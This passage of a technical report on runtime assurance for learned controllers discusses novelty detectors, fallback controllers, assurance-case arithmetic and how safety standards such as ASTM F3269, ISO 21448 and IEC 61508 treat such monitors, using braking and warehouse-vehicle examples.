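$D$ measures how well the gate's observations distinguish the two roads. If the roads look identical, $D$ is 0, and a gate that permits the command 95% of the time on the dry road also permits it at least 95% of the time on the slippery one. If $D$ is 0.3, the gate still permits the command on the slippery road at least 65% of the time.

No novelty detector that uses the same observations can overcome this limit. The engineers can show in advance that the road will never be slippery, or they can let the gate permit only actions that are safe on both roads, which in this example means switching to the fallback at 45 m on every road. They could also improve the observations, for instance by adding a sensor that measures grip.

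### Allowing for a limited change

Cherenson and colleagues build such an allowance into the switch. They assume the real disturbances differ from the modelled ones by at most a known radius $r$. At each step, the monitor simulates many journeys in which the learned or conventional controller runs for a while and the fallback then takes over. A journey counts as a failure if its safety margin is no more than $L r$, where $L$ is the most the margin can change per unit of disturbance. The monitor then selects the latest switching time with an acceptably low failure rate.

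The extra margin can be larger than necessary. In the braking example, a radius of 2 m/s² covers the drop from 5 to 3 m/s². In that range, the stopping distance changes by up to 12.5 m for each 1 m/s² of braking, so the rule adds 25 m and switches at 55 m, although 45 m would be enough.

In simulation, the vehicle that cannot stop stayed safe from 24 of 25 starting positions with the method, compared with 4 of 25 with an earlier version that did not allow for random disturbances and changed conditions. For a simulated racing car under changed conditions, the method raised the share of successful half-laps from 76% to 92%, and the fallback controlled the car only 2.3% of the time. But the researchers had no proof for the racing car's fallback, so the racing results show that the method can help, not that its guarantee applied.

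In practice, the right radius may be unknown. Cherenson and colleagues suggest treating it as a setting that trades performance for robustness. The guarantee then holds only for changes smaller than the chosen value.

### A recoverability check guarded by a novelty detector

These remedies suggest combining a recoverability check with a novelty detector. The check determines when to switch to the fallback and provides the guarantee. The detector detects signs that the check's assumptions no longer hold, such as weaker brakes or a poor position estimate. When it raises an alarm, the system slows down, uses more cautious assumptions or switches to the fallback.

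Under Wan and colleagues' second condition, the detector should only be able to restrict what the learned controller may do. A high novelty score can justify forbidding more actions, but the system must run the recoverability check even when the score is low. If the detector misses a novelty, the system is then still at least as well protected as it would be with the check alone.

Fallback-Safe MPC already combines the two in this way for perception. It works because losing the camera does not affect the brakes, so a plan made just before the fault remains valid. If the brakes change, that plan may fail too. The table shows what happens on the slippery road if the fallback takes over as soon as the detector raises its alarm.

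| Distance at the alarm | Check that assumes 5 m/s² | Result with 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Recoverable | Stops 5 m before the obstacle |
| 40 m | Recoverable | Hits the obstacle at 5.5 m/s |
| 30 m | Only just recoverable | Hits the obstacle at 9.5 m/s |

Between 45 m and 30 m, the alarm is correct and the check is satisfied, but the vehicle can't stop in time. To close this gap, the system must already be recoverable under the more cautious assumption before the alarm. It could always switch to the fallback at 45 m, or approach obstacles at 12 m/s instead of 15 m/s so that it can stop within 30 m even on the slippery road. Either precaution protects the vehicle without an alarm, as long as the brakes achieve at least 3 m/s². The novelty detector matters for changes beyond that allowance, for which the system has no proven recovery plan.

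The detector's reliability is also unproved for unknown changes. Suppose an assumption fails in 1 journey in 1,000, and the detector raises a timely alarm in 90% of those journeys. If the response always works, 1 journey in 10,000 remains unprotected. But the 90% has to come from tests with known changes. For a change that nobody has tested, engineers can't prove a detection rate above zero, so the lowest rate of unprotected journeys they can prove is again 1 in 1,000.

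Multiplying such probabilities can also mislead, because one event may disable several protections. In Sinha and colleagues' runway test, rain made the camera images harder to interpret, and the fallback was to brake. On a real runway, the same rain would also reduce the aircraft's grip. Even if the monitor raised its alarm on time, the fallback plan could allow too little distance to stop, unless the engineers had accounted for braking on a wet runway.

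## What the detector contributes to an assurance case

An assurance case can use a novelty detector to check an assumption or to reduce a risk. The assumption is that situations in service resemble those in which the developers trained and tested the learned controller. If they don't, the test results may not apply. Reducing the risk also requires a fallback controller, because an alarm alone doesn't prevent harm.

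### An argument for the warehouse vehicle

Suppose the regulator tolerates at most 0.0005 collisions per hour from the warehouse vehicle, or one every 2,000 hours. The developers allot 0.0002 per hour to familiar situations and 0.0003 to everything connected with unfamiliar ones. They must then support the top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe in this warehouse, with four smaller claims.

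| Subject | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | In situations like those in training, the learned controller causes at most 0.0002 collisions per hour. | Tests of the frozen controller |
| Detection | If an unfamiliar situation would lead to a collision, the detector nearly always raises the alarm in time. | Trials with disturbances that the developers did not use in training |
| Fallback | After an alarm, the vehicle nearly always stops without a collision and is safe where it stands. | Braking tests and a proof for the recoverable set |
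| False alarms | Needless stops rarely cause collisions. | Alarm counts and records of what followed each stop |

Safety engineers often draw assurance arguments as diagrams in the Goal Structuring Notation. Rectangles show claims, rounded boxes show context, and a diamond marks a claim that still lacks support. Bragg and Habli used this notation for their reinforcement learning argument.

The detector helps check whether the claim about normal operation still applies. An alarm means that the test results may no longer describe what the vehicle will do, even if the vehicle is in no danger. Developers can count the detector as reducing risk only if they also establish the claims about detection and fallback, and evidence for one cannot make up for a failure of the other. Guidance published in 2022 by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) includes the objective that operational inputs inconsistent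 with the training inputs "are tolerated", which requires more than detecting them.

A requirement for "a robust detector" would be impossible to test, so Hodge and colleagues want developers to specify a detection rate and a false-alarm rate before they build the detector. For the vehicle, they could require the detector to catch 90% of dangerous novelties before the last useful moment, with at most one false alarm per hour.

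### What AMLAS and SACE cover

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, explains how to build such cases for machine-learning components. It provides safety case patterns, which are reusable templates for arguments, and a process for generating the evidence that fills them in. AMLAS assumes that the safety requirements the wider system places on the component are correct, and leaves the evidence for them to the overall safety case.

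York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, now in an edition by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), also combines patterns with a process, but for a complete autonomous system. The distinction between component and system matters for a novelty detector because the brakes, the switch and the place where the vehicle stops are outside the machine-learning component. A detector could meet all its requirements even if the system's fallback does not work.

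AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, where developers can compare each output with a correct answer. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted it as AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They argue that safety requirements for a learned controller should usually apply to sequences of steps, because nobody knows in advance which individual commands are safe. Their worked example has no novelty detector, so the last column of the table shows where one would fit.

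| AMLAS-RL stage | Main product | Place for a novelty detector |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the controller | Decide which harms an alarm should prevent |
| Safety requirements | Requirements that the engineers can implement and test | Set the detection rate, false-alarm rate and deadline |
| Data management | Plans for training, internal testing and independent verification | Reserve disturbances for the verification team |
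| Model learning | Trained controller, development log and internal test results | Fit the detector to the frozen controller and set the threshold |
| Verification | Results from an independent team | Test the detector and fallback together |
| Deployment | Tests of the complete system and a log of erroneous behaviour | Record each alarm with the events around it |

The developers don't see the verification plan while they build the controller, so they also couldn't tune a novelty detector to the test disturbances.

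### A vehicle that passed the general tests

Imrie and colleagues' example is a simulated delivery vehicle with two driven wheels. Its 48 range readings locate the destination, an obstacle and several unsafe zones. It must reach the destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The developers trained it with all the objects in random positions.

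The verification team ran 500 missions with random starting positions and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

| Measure | Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the destination | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

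A simplified probabilistic model, built from 5,000 further missions, also met all three requirements. Imrie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the vehicle fails two of them near the obstacle and the developers should revise the training and test plans.

A novelty detector might not have caught the weakness that targeted tests found when the controller started near the obstacle. Training with random positions could also produce such starts, so a detector might have scored them as familiar. Because the weakness lies inside the operating conditions, the targeted tests belong under the claim about normal operation. If such failures appeared at the deployment stage, Imrie and colleagues would consider overriding the controller with a predefined safe action.

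The example also shows how easily an assurance case can claim too much. With 500 missions, a result of 60.8% is compatible with a true success rate from about 56% to 65%, so it does not establish the required 60%. The drop to 57.6% could also be due to chance. The requirement limits the time each mission spends in unsafe zones, but the 15.5 steps reported is an average, so many missions could have exceeded 20.

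### Three questions about confidence

Haider and colleagues add a confidence argument, which gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. For a novelty detector and its fallback, the confidence argument must include answers to three questions.

- *Do the engineers understand the context in which unknown situations arise?* They can't list the unknowns, but they can work out how a change would show up. A strange obstacle appears in the camera image, whereas a slippery floor may appear only when the vehicle brakes. The network that Schmoeller Roza and colleagues trained on warehouse images did not rebuild all the floor texture. They considered this minor in their tests, but it would matter if the hazard were oil or a large crack.
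- *Is the evidence about detection valid?* On the robot arm, three detectors had almost the same AUROC but differed in how often their alarms came in time. Hodge and colleagues likewise criticise researchers who treat a detector's recall or accuracy as a measure of safety.
- *Does detection together with the fallback reduce harm?* An answer has to combine the detection rate, the success rate of the fallback and the harm from needless interventions.

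A good test result does not show that the detector covers the main hazards at a particular site. A detector may catch every unfamiliar obstacle in a valid test and still be wrong for a warehouse where the main danger is a wet floor.

### From detection rate to harm rate

A simple formula answers the third question:

$$H = n(1 - d f) + a h$$

Here $n$ is the number of novel situations per hour that the learned controller would mishandle, each causing one harmful event. The detector catches a share $d$ of them in time, and the fallback prevents the harm in a share $f$ of those it catches. The detector also raises $a$ false alarms per hour, and each needless switch to the fallback causes harm with probability $h$.

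Suppose $n$ is 0.001 per hour, $d$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.95. There is one false alarm per hour, and one needless stop in 10,000 causes a collision, so $h$ is 0.0001. Then

$$H = 0.001\,(1 - 0.855) + 1 \times 0.0001 = 0.000245$$

Without the detector, the rate of harm would be 0.001. A 90% detection rate and a fallback that succeeds 95% of the time reduce it by a factor of about four, to about 0.00025. This narrowly meets the warehouse limit of 0.0003 for unfamiliar situations. False alarms cause 41% of the remaining harm.

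| Change to the example | Harmful events per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 0.000245 |
| Perfect detection ($d = 1$) | 0.000150 |
| Perfect fallback ($f = 1$) | 0.000200 |
| One false alarm in 10 hours ($a = 0.1$) | 0.000155 |

Cutting false alarms by 90% would help almost as much as perfect detection. Engineers could do this by raising the alarm threshold, but the detector would then miss more novel situations. In this example, raising it is worthwhile as long as the rate of timely detection stays above about 80%.

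The detector helps only when $n d f$ exceeds $a h$. If the controller mishandled only 0.0001 novel situations per hour, the same detector would do slightly more harm than good.

Engineers can get the wrong answer by measuring $d$ and $f$ separately. Suppose the detector catches every slippery floor, where the brakes fail, and misses every strange obstacle, where the brakes would work. If the two hazards are equally common, detection and the fallback each have a 50% success rate, which suggests that the system prevents 25% of the harm when it actually prevents none. Engineers therefore have to measure the fallback's success rate in the situations that the detector catches. On Haider and colleagues' robot arm, the best detector's timely alarms would have let the motionless fallback prevent about 62% of the drops. With that figure in place of 85.5%, the vehicle's harm rate would be 0.00048,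 which is above the limit.

The formula leaves out failures in familiar situations, because the detector is not designed to catch them. It also treats all harm as equally severe. Its weakest input is $n$, since nobody can count unfamiliar situations in advance. To support a rate of at most 0.001 per hour with 95% confidence, the developers would need about 3,000 hours of representative operation in which the controller mishandled no unfamiliar situation.

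### Two workshop papers from Fraunhofer

Two papers from a February 2023 workshop on AI safety show how much an assurance argument depends on the fallback. Fraunhofer researchers worked on both. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues followed their warehouse experiment with a list of steps towards an assurance case. Eilers, Burton and colleagues used a much simpler environment in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, but they set out part of the argument itself.

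The agent moves up, down, left or right on a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles. Several separately trained agents vote on each move, and the detector computes the variance of the four vote counts. If ten agents all choose "up", the counts are 10, 0, 0 and 0, and the variance is 18.75. A split of 3, 3, 2 and 2 gives 0.25, which suggests that the agents are uncertain. But the agents may also split 5, 5, 0 and 0 because two routes are equally good. This gives a variance of 6.25, so a threshold above that value would cause a false alarm.

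To remove this effect, Eilers and colleagues replace the unknown obstacle with a familiar one and recalculate the variance. The new score is the variance with the familiar obstacle minus the variance with the unknown one. If the agents split 5–5 in both cases, the score is 0. If they split 5–5 around the familiar obstacle but 3–3–2–2 around the unknown one, the score is 6.

The tests covered every combination of positions for the agent and the unknown obstacle. A miss meant the agent would hit the obstacle without a warning, and a false alarm was a warning outside a set area around the obstacle.

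| Monitor | Mean probability of a miss | Mean probability of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% | – |
| Disagreement between agents | 0.386% | 11.5% |
| Disagreement compared with a familiar obstacle | 0.245% | 11.2% |

The paper describes the final reduction as about 20-fold compared with no monitor and 1.75-fold compared with plain disagreement, but the figures in the table give about 17-fold and 1.6-fold. Eilers and colleagues present the sequence as repeated improvement of an assurance case. For example, plain disagreement would miss a safety target of 0.3%, but the comparison with a familiar obstacle would meet it. A further round could then address the false alarms.

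This conclusion assumes that the agent avoids the obstacle after every warning, so $f$ is 1. If the fallback succeeded in 95% of cases with a warning, the probability of hitting the obstacle would be about 0.44%, above the 0.3% target. To meet the target, the fallback would have to succeed in at least 98.6% of these cases. The experiment did not test a fallback.

The comparison also requires knowing which obstacle to replace. The researchers knew this because they had placed the unknown obstacle themselves, but a vehicle in service would first have to identify the unfamiliar object. Eilers and colleagues call for work on more realistic applications before anyone relies on such evidence for certification.

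Their argument usefully includes its own possible defeaters, meaning facts that would undermine it. The description of the environment may be incomplete, the tests may not represent unknown cases, or the analysis may have overlooked a cause of failure. Engineers can express confidence in an argument by counting the defeaters they have ruled out, but they can rule out several minor ones and still leave a decisive one, such as an untested fallback.

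Schmoeller Roza and colleagues leave the fallback for later work and propose using the novelty score as an upper limit on risk. If there is a 30% probability that a situation is unfamiliar, the probability of a failure caused by unfamiliarity can't exceed 30%. The logic is sound, but their score is not a probability. To convert it into one, they would need to know how common unfamiliar situations are in service.

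### What 299 successful trials support

A claim about detection needs evidence on misses. Suppose a detector really misses 1% of the situations that need an alarm. The chance that it gets through 299 independent trials without a miss is

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

If a detector's true miss rate were 1%, the probability of 299 independent trials without a miss would be just below 5%, so that result supports a miss rate under 1% with 95% confidence. With one miss, the same claim requires 473 trials in total. Supporting a miss rate under 0.1% requires 2,995 trials without a miss. The team has to fix the number of trials beforehand, because adding trials until the result looks good gives it extra chances to pass.

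A trial of the detector is a situation in which the learned controller would have caused harm and the fallback needed a timely alarm to prevent it. Three hundred time steps from one journey count as one trial, and repeating the same disturbance from slightly different starting positions may add little evidence.

The trials must also be a random sample of the dangerous novelties that will occur in service. Invented disturbances are not, because engineers choose ones they can imagine and simulate. These are probably also easier to detect, because the same engineers chose the sensors and the score.

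Haider and colleagues ran 500 disturbed episodes, but with only five kinds of disturbance. Even if those five were a random sample of the kinds that occur in reality, catching all five every time would only show with 95% confidence that a detector misses less than 45% of kinds, since a detector that missed 45% would still catch all five with probability $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$.

Let $u$ be the share of real dangerous novelties that belong to kinds the trials did not represent. If the trials support a miss rate of 1% for the other kinds, the most that the developers can claim overall is

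$$\text{miss rate} \le 0.01\,(1-u) + u$$

The limit is about 6% when $u = 0.05$ and about 21% when $u = 0.2$. More trials of the same kinds reduce only the 1% and cannot reveal $u$. An independent team may produce more kinds of disturbance, but it also has to imagine them. Hodge and colleagues report that the measured performance of detectors depends heavily on which unfamiliar examples the evaluation uses.

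### A second channel that may be perfect

Multiplying the learned controller's failure rate by the detector's miss rate can understate how often the system fails, because both may fail on the same journeys. For example, the controller may fail to recognise a dark obstacle, and the detector may classify the same obstacle as ordinary floor. If the controller fails on one journey in 1,000 and the detector misses 1% of the disturbances in its tests, multiplying the rates gives one failure in 100,000 journeys. But if the detector misses every one of the controller's failures, the system still fails on one journey in 1,000.

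Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, found a case where multiplication is valid. One channel is complex and sometimes fails. The other is so simple that engineers may be able to show that it never fails. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If either channel can bring the system to a safe state, then

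$$P(\text{system fails}) \le p_A\, p_B$$

The two probabilities can be multiplied because perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. If the simple channel is perfect, it handles every demand correctly, including those hardest for the complex channel. If it is imperfect, the bound assumes that it fails whenever the complex channel does. With $p_A = 0.001$ and 99% confidence that the simple channel is perfect, the bound is $0.001 \times 0.01$, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

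A novelty detector is a poor candidate for the simple channel. Familiar and novel inputs can get overlapping scores, so its designers expect it to miss some novel inputs. The probability that the channel is imperfect, $p_B$, is therefore 1, and the detector does not reduce the failure probability calculated from the formula. The recoverability check and a braking fallback are better candidates because engineers can prove that they work under stated assumptions.

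The channel is perfect only if those assumptions hold. If the check assumes a dry floor and the warehouse floor is sometimes wet, the channel is certainly imperfect. Engineers could limit the claim to floors with a minimum grip, but they would then have to show separately that the floor's grip stays above that minimum. A detector can support this part of the case by watching for signs of poor grip, although its misses then count against the claim.

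The 99% is also a judgement about a proof, the software and the assumptions, so a regulator may reasonably dispute it. Doubts about the two channels can also be correlated. Suppose the developers are equally likely to have understood the vehicle well, in which case $p_A = 0.0001$ and $p_B = 0.001$, or badly, in which case $p_A = 0.0019$ and $p_B = 0.019$. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average product is 0.000018 instead of 0.00001. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat uncertainty about the two values as a separate step in the argument.

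### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case written before deployment relies on estimates of $n$, $a$ and the other quantities, some of which are gradually replaced by data from operation. A dynamic assurance case uses that data to revise the argument over the system's life. Bragg and Habli cite three principles for dynamic assurance from Denney and colleagues: keep recalculating confidence in the safety of current operations, make the supporting argument more formal, and divide the work between people and automated tools.

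An alarm log is useful evidence for an assurance case. Bragg and Habli distinguish lagging indicators, such as past accidents, from leading indicators, which give warning before an accident. A rise in alarms is a leading indicator. If false alarms occur independently at a normal rate of one per hour, 1,000 hours should produce between about 940 and 1,060 of them. A count of 1,300 would be a reason to look for a change in the warehouse or the vehicle, although the count varies more when alarms cluster.

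The alarm log can also provide evidence about untested kinds of situation. Suppose staff investigate 200 alarms and find 20 causes that occurred only once. The chance that the next alarm has a new cause is then about 20/200, or 10%, according to the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule. This estimate applies only to causes that trigger the detector.

The detector's misses don't appear in the alarm log, and they are too rare to find by checking periods without alarms at random. In the earlier example, the detector misses one dangerous situation in 10,000 hours, so someone who reviewed a random 1% of those hours would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The recoverability check is a better way to find misses. Each time it forces the vehicle to brake while the novelty score is low, staff can investigate whether the detector missed something or the situation was familiar but dangerous.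 Workers' reports of near misses can reveal some of the misses that this check doesn't catch.

Hodge and colleagues explain that alarms may lead developers to retrain the controller and the detector and to revise the safety case, including the ODD. If the warehouse now stores goods in green containers, for instance, the developers can add the containers to the ODD and train the controller to avoid them. They can instead restrict the ODD and leave the controller unchanged, but then somebody has to keep green containers out of the aisles.

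Retraining invalidates much of the old evidence. The developers have to recalibrate the threshold on new familiar episodes, and a 1% bound on false alarms requires at least 99 of them. The trials for misses also have to start again, because a faster controller may need earlier alarms. Disturbances added to the training data can no longer test the detector's response to novelty, so the verification team needs new ones. The proof for the recoverability check and fallback can stay in place if it makes no assumption about the learned controller, as in Wan and colleagues' theory.

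Adding alarm data to the detector's training set can hide a danger. After training on the green containers, the detector will score them as familiar and stop raising alarms for them, even if the controller still hits some. Developers should therefore keep the containers out of the detector's training set until separate tests show that the new controller handles them safely.

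## What safety standards ask of a runtime monitor

A regulator who reviews the warehouse vehicle's safety case will compare it with published standards. Unlike a law, which binds everyone it covers, a standard binds only those whom a law, regulator or contract obliges to follow it, and part of its text is usually advice. Technical reports and roadmaps contain no requirements. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options.

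### Four assured components around an unassured one

F3269 is the most specific of these documents about runtime assurance. It was written with uncrewed aircraft in mind and applies to any "complex function", meaning hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance. A learned controller fits that description, and the standard lists reinforcement learning among its keywords.

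Four assured components surround the complex function. An input manager checks incoming data, for example by rejecting a compass heading outside 0 to 360 degrees. A safety monitor compares the behaviour of the complex function or the aircraft with a trigger threshold. If the behaviour exceeds the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function (the standard's term for a fallback controller), and a switch transfers control to it.

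The trigger threshold lies inside a second boundary, the predefined bounds, and the recovery function has to keep the aircraft within them. If the aircraft leaves the bounds, the runtime assurance system has failed, even if its alarm was correct. ASTM illustrates the design with the ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 fighters, where the unassured function is the human pilot. An autopilot takes over when impact is imminent and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. This requires locating the ground, but not detecting unusual behavior by the pilot.

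Designers also have to work out where the protection applies. Let $D_{RF_i}$ be the operating points at which they can show in advance that recovery function $i$ works, and $D_{M_j}$ the points at which they can show that monitor $j$ detects misbehaviour. The coverage is

$$D_{RTA} = \left(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\right) \cap \left(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\right)$$

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's developers can assure its fallback on dry floors, which account for 90% of operating hours, and its monitor in good light, which accounts for 80%. The coverage is then dry floors in good light, which make up 72% of the hours if the two conditions are independent and could make up as little as 70% if they are not. F3269 requires designers to keep the system within its coverage, so this vehicle would have to stay out of dark aisles and off wet floors. A learned novelty detector extends the coverage only if the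 developers can show in advance where it works.

| Subject | Required by F3269 | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Develop every runtime assurance component to the level that the system's specification demands | Avoid using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function |
| Detection | Detect behaviour that indicates the system will leave its safe state | Keep false alarms at an acceptable rate |
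| Timing | Quantify delays from sensor input to the end of the recovery | Add safety margins to the bounds and threshold |
| Switching | Prevent harmful jolts when control changes hands | Prevent frequent switching back and forth |
| Recovery | Have a recovery output ready and keep the system within its bounds | Return to the normal operating region |

F3269's provision on the false-alarm rate is only a recommendation, although false alarms accounted for 41% of the remaining harm in the warehouse calculation. A developer could therefore comply with the standard and still have a monitor that interrupts far too often, unless the system's own specification limits the rate.

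### European aviation: reinforcement learning in the guidance first

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much human involvement it requires. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A learned controller that flies an aircraft without supervision would be Level 3.

EASA's concept paper is guidance for companies that plan to apply for approval. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. One of its objectives is to monitor whether inputs stay within the operating limits in both range and distribution, which is nearly a description of a novelty detector. Proposed Issue 03, which EASA released in June 2026 for a ten-week consultation, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3.

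The guidance also covers cases where assurance is incomplete. Under the 2021 edition, the applicant decides whether the evidence about learning and explainability is sufficient. If it isn't, the applicant has to add safety risk mitigation, such as a runtime monitor with a fallback. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann of NASA's Ames Research Center, lists the relevant objectives.

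Binding rules are less developed. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 under rulemaking task RMT.0742. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by 10 September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The AI assurance rules in the first proposal would cover an autoencoder used as a novelty detector but not the reinforcement learning controller it monitors.

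### An aviation standard that starts with supervised learning

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are jointly drafting *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) on the development of machine-learning components. Its first issue covers only models that are trained by supervised learning and don't change in service. It also excludes airborne functions above development assurance level C, on a scale from A, for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for those with no effect on safety. A detector that was the only safeguard against a learned controller causing a crash would need a level above C, so the first issue would not cover it.

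The draft was due to be published in June 2026, but the target is now 31 December 2026, according to *WG-114*, the page of EUROCAE's AI working group. A report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due by 30 June 2027. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper with contributors from Airbus, Thales and others, also began with offline supervised learning as a reasonable first step towards certification.

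The restriction in the first issue seems to admit PEDM and exclude autoencoders, for a reason that has little to do with which is safer. PEDM counts as supervised because its training data contain the next state it has to predict. An autoencoder has no labels, and engineers usually class it as unsupervised.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and it favours gradual introduction, starting with lower-risk uses. A frozen controller counts as learned AI. The roadmap is a plan of work, not a standard that applicants can comply with, and it sets no performance figure for a monitor. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository,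 still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Road vehicles: faults, insufficiencies and the unknown

The car industry divides the same problem among several standards. The second edition of ISO 26262 (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It assigns each safety requirement an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. It does not deal specifically with machine learning. It covers a broken camera, but not a policy that misjudges a green obstacle when the camera is working.

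ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the second case under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to make known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to watch for new hazards once vehicles are on the road.

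"Unknown" in ISO 21448 means unknown to the engineers, whereas a novelty detector measures distance from the training data. A scenario can be common in the training data and still unknown to the engineers, for example if a simulator generates thousands of scenes in which a low sun hides a pedestrian and nobody notices the pattern. The detector is unlikely to flag such a scenario. It can still help engineers find other unknown scenarios, because investigating an alarm may reveal one. ISO 21448 permits but does not require a detector for this purpose.

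ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles and is not limited to one kind of learning. It calls for safety requirements on the AI components, an assurance argument and continued checks in operation. A novelty detector can serve as one of the architectural measures available to developers. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster and with less consensus than a full standard.

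UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) covers autonomous products and is built around the safety case. It prescribes no particular technology, so a learned controller is within its scope. Developers must define safety performance indicators, each of which ties a measurable limit to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is in doubt and someone has to respond.

Even a slow novelty detector can be useful here, because an indicator doesn't require the alarm to come before a collision. The warehouse developers could set limits on the number of alarms per 1,000 hours and the share of forced stops with a low novelty score, two signs of trouble they already log.

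### IEC 61508, TR 5469 and the EU AI Act

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industry standards derive from it. Its 2010 edition predates the current use of neural networks, and its tables of software techniques recommend against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above. Developers can depart from this recommendation if they justify it, but few would want to begin a certification project by doing so.

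ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, fills part of the gap. It classifies AI by what the system uses it for and by how far existing safety methods can handle it. A detector that triggers an emergency stop is part of the safety function. One that only triggers extra stops is outside the safety function but can still affect it, for example by making the fallback act more often. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to provide them, along with guidance and examples.

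Article 15 of the EU AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in their surroundings. Developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, so a fallback controller is allowed but not required. The article gives no figures for detection or false alarms.

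An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the Act obliges EU lawmakers and regulators to take its requirements into account when they write the rules for those sectors.

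| Document | Edition or status | Reinforcement learning | Monitoring and fallback | Evidence a novelty detector could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | 2021 | In scope as an unassured function | Both required for compliance | Early signs of misbehaviour, if the detector itself is assured |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 02 (2024); Issue 03 proposed in June 2026 | Added in proposed Issue 03 | Guidance on input monitoring and risk mitigation | Whether inputs match the design data |
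| EASA rulemaking RMT.0742 | First proposal under review | Left for later | General framework; details by sector to follow | Same as for the concept paper |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due December 2026 | Left for a later issue | Development process up to level C | Little for a learned controller until the scope widens |
| FAA roadmap | 2024 | Not excluded | No requirements | None specified |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Not addressed | Fault detection and a safe reaction within a time limit | Signs of sensor or actuator faults |
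| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Not excluded | Search for unknown hazards; monitoring in the field | Candidates for unknown hazardous scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Not excluded | Safety measures in design and operation | Detection results and field data |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | In scope | Safety performance indicators required | Alarm and miss counts |
| IEC 61508 | Second edition, 2010 | Not addressed | Integrity level for every safety function | Failure rate per demand |
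| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024; successor TS 22440 | Not excluded | Advice only | Basis for classifying the detector's role |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | In scope if high-risk | Resilience required; fallback optional | Response to errors and changed surroundings |

### The detector inherits the requirement

Most of these frameworks require a component that the safety case relies on to be trustworthy enough for its job. F3269 lists this as its first system requirement, and IEC 61508 quantifies it. For a safety function needed no more than about once a year, each integrity level limits the average probability that the function fails when needed. The last column shows how many independent, representative trials without a failure would support the upper limit at 95% confidence.

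| Level | Permitted probability of failure | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 |

The limit applies to the whole function, from sensor to brakes. In the earlier warehouse example, the detector caught 90% of dangerous novelties and the fallback handled 95% of those, so the function failed on 14.5% of dangerous novelties, which is too many even for SIL 1. IEC 61508 would instead apply hourly limits because the vehicle needs the function more than once a year, but the example fails those too. Besides meeting the failure limit, developers must follow the standard's requirements for specifying, building and checking the function.

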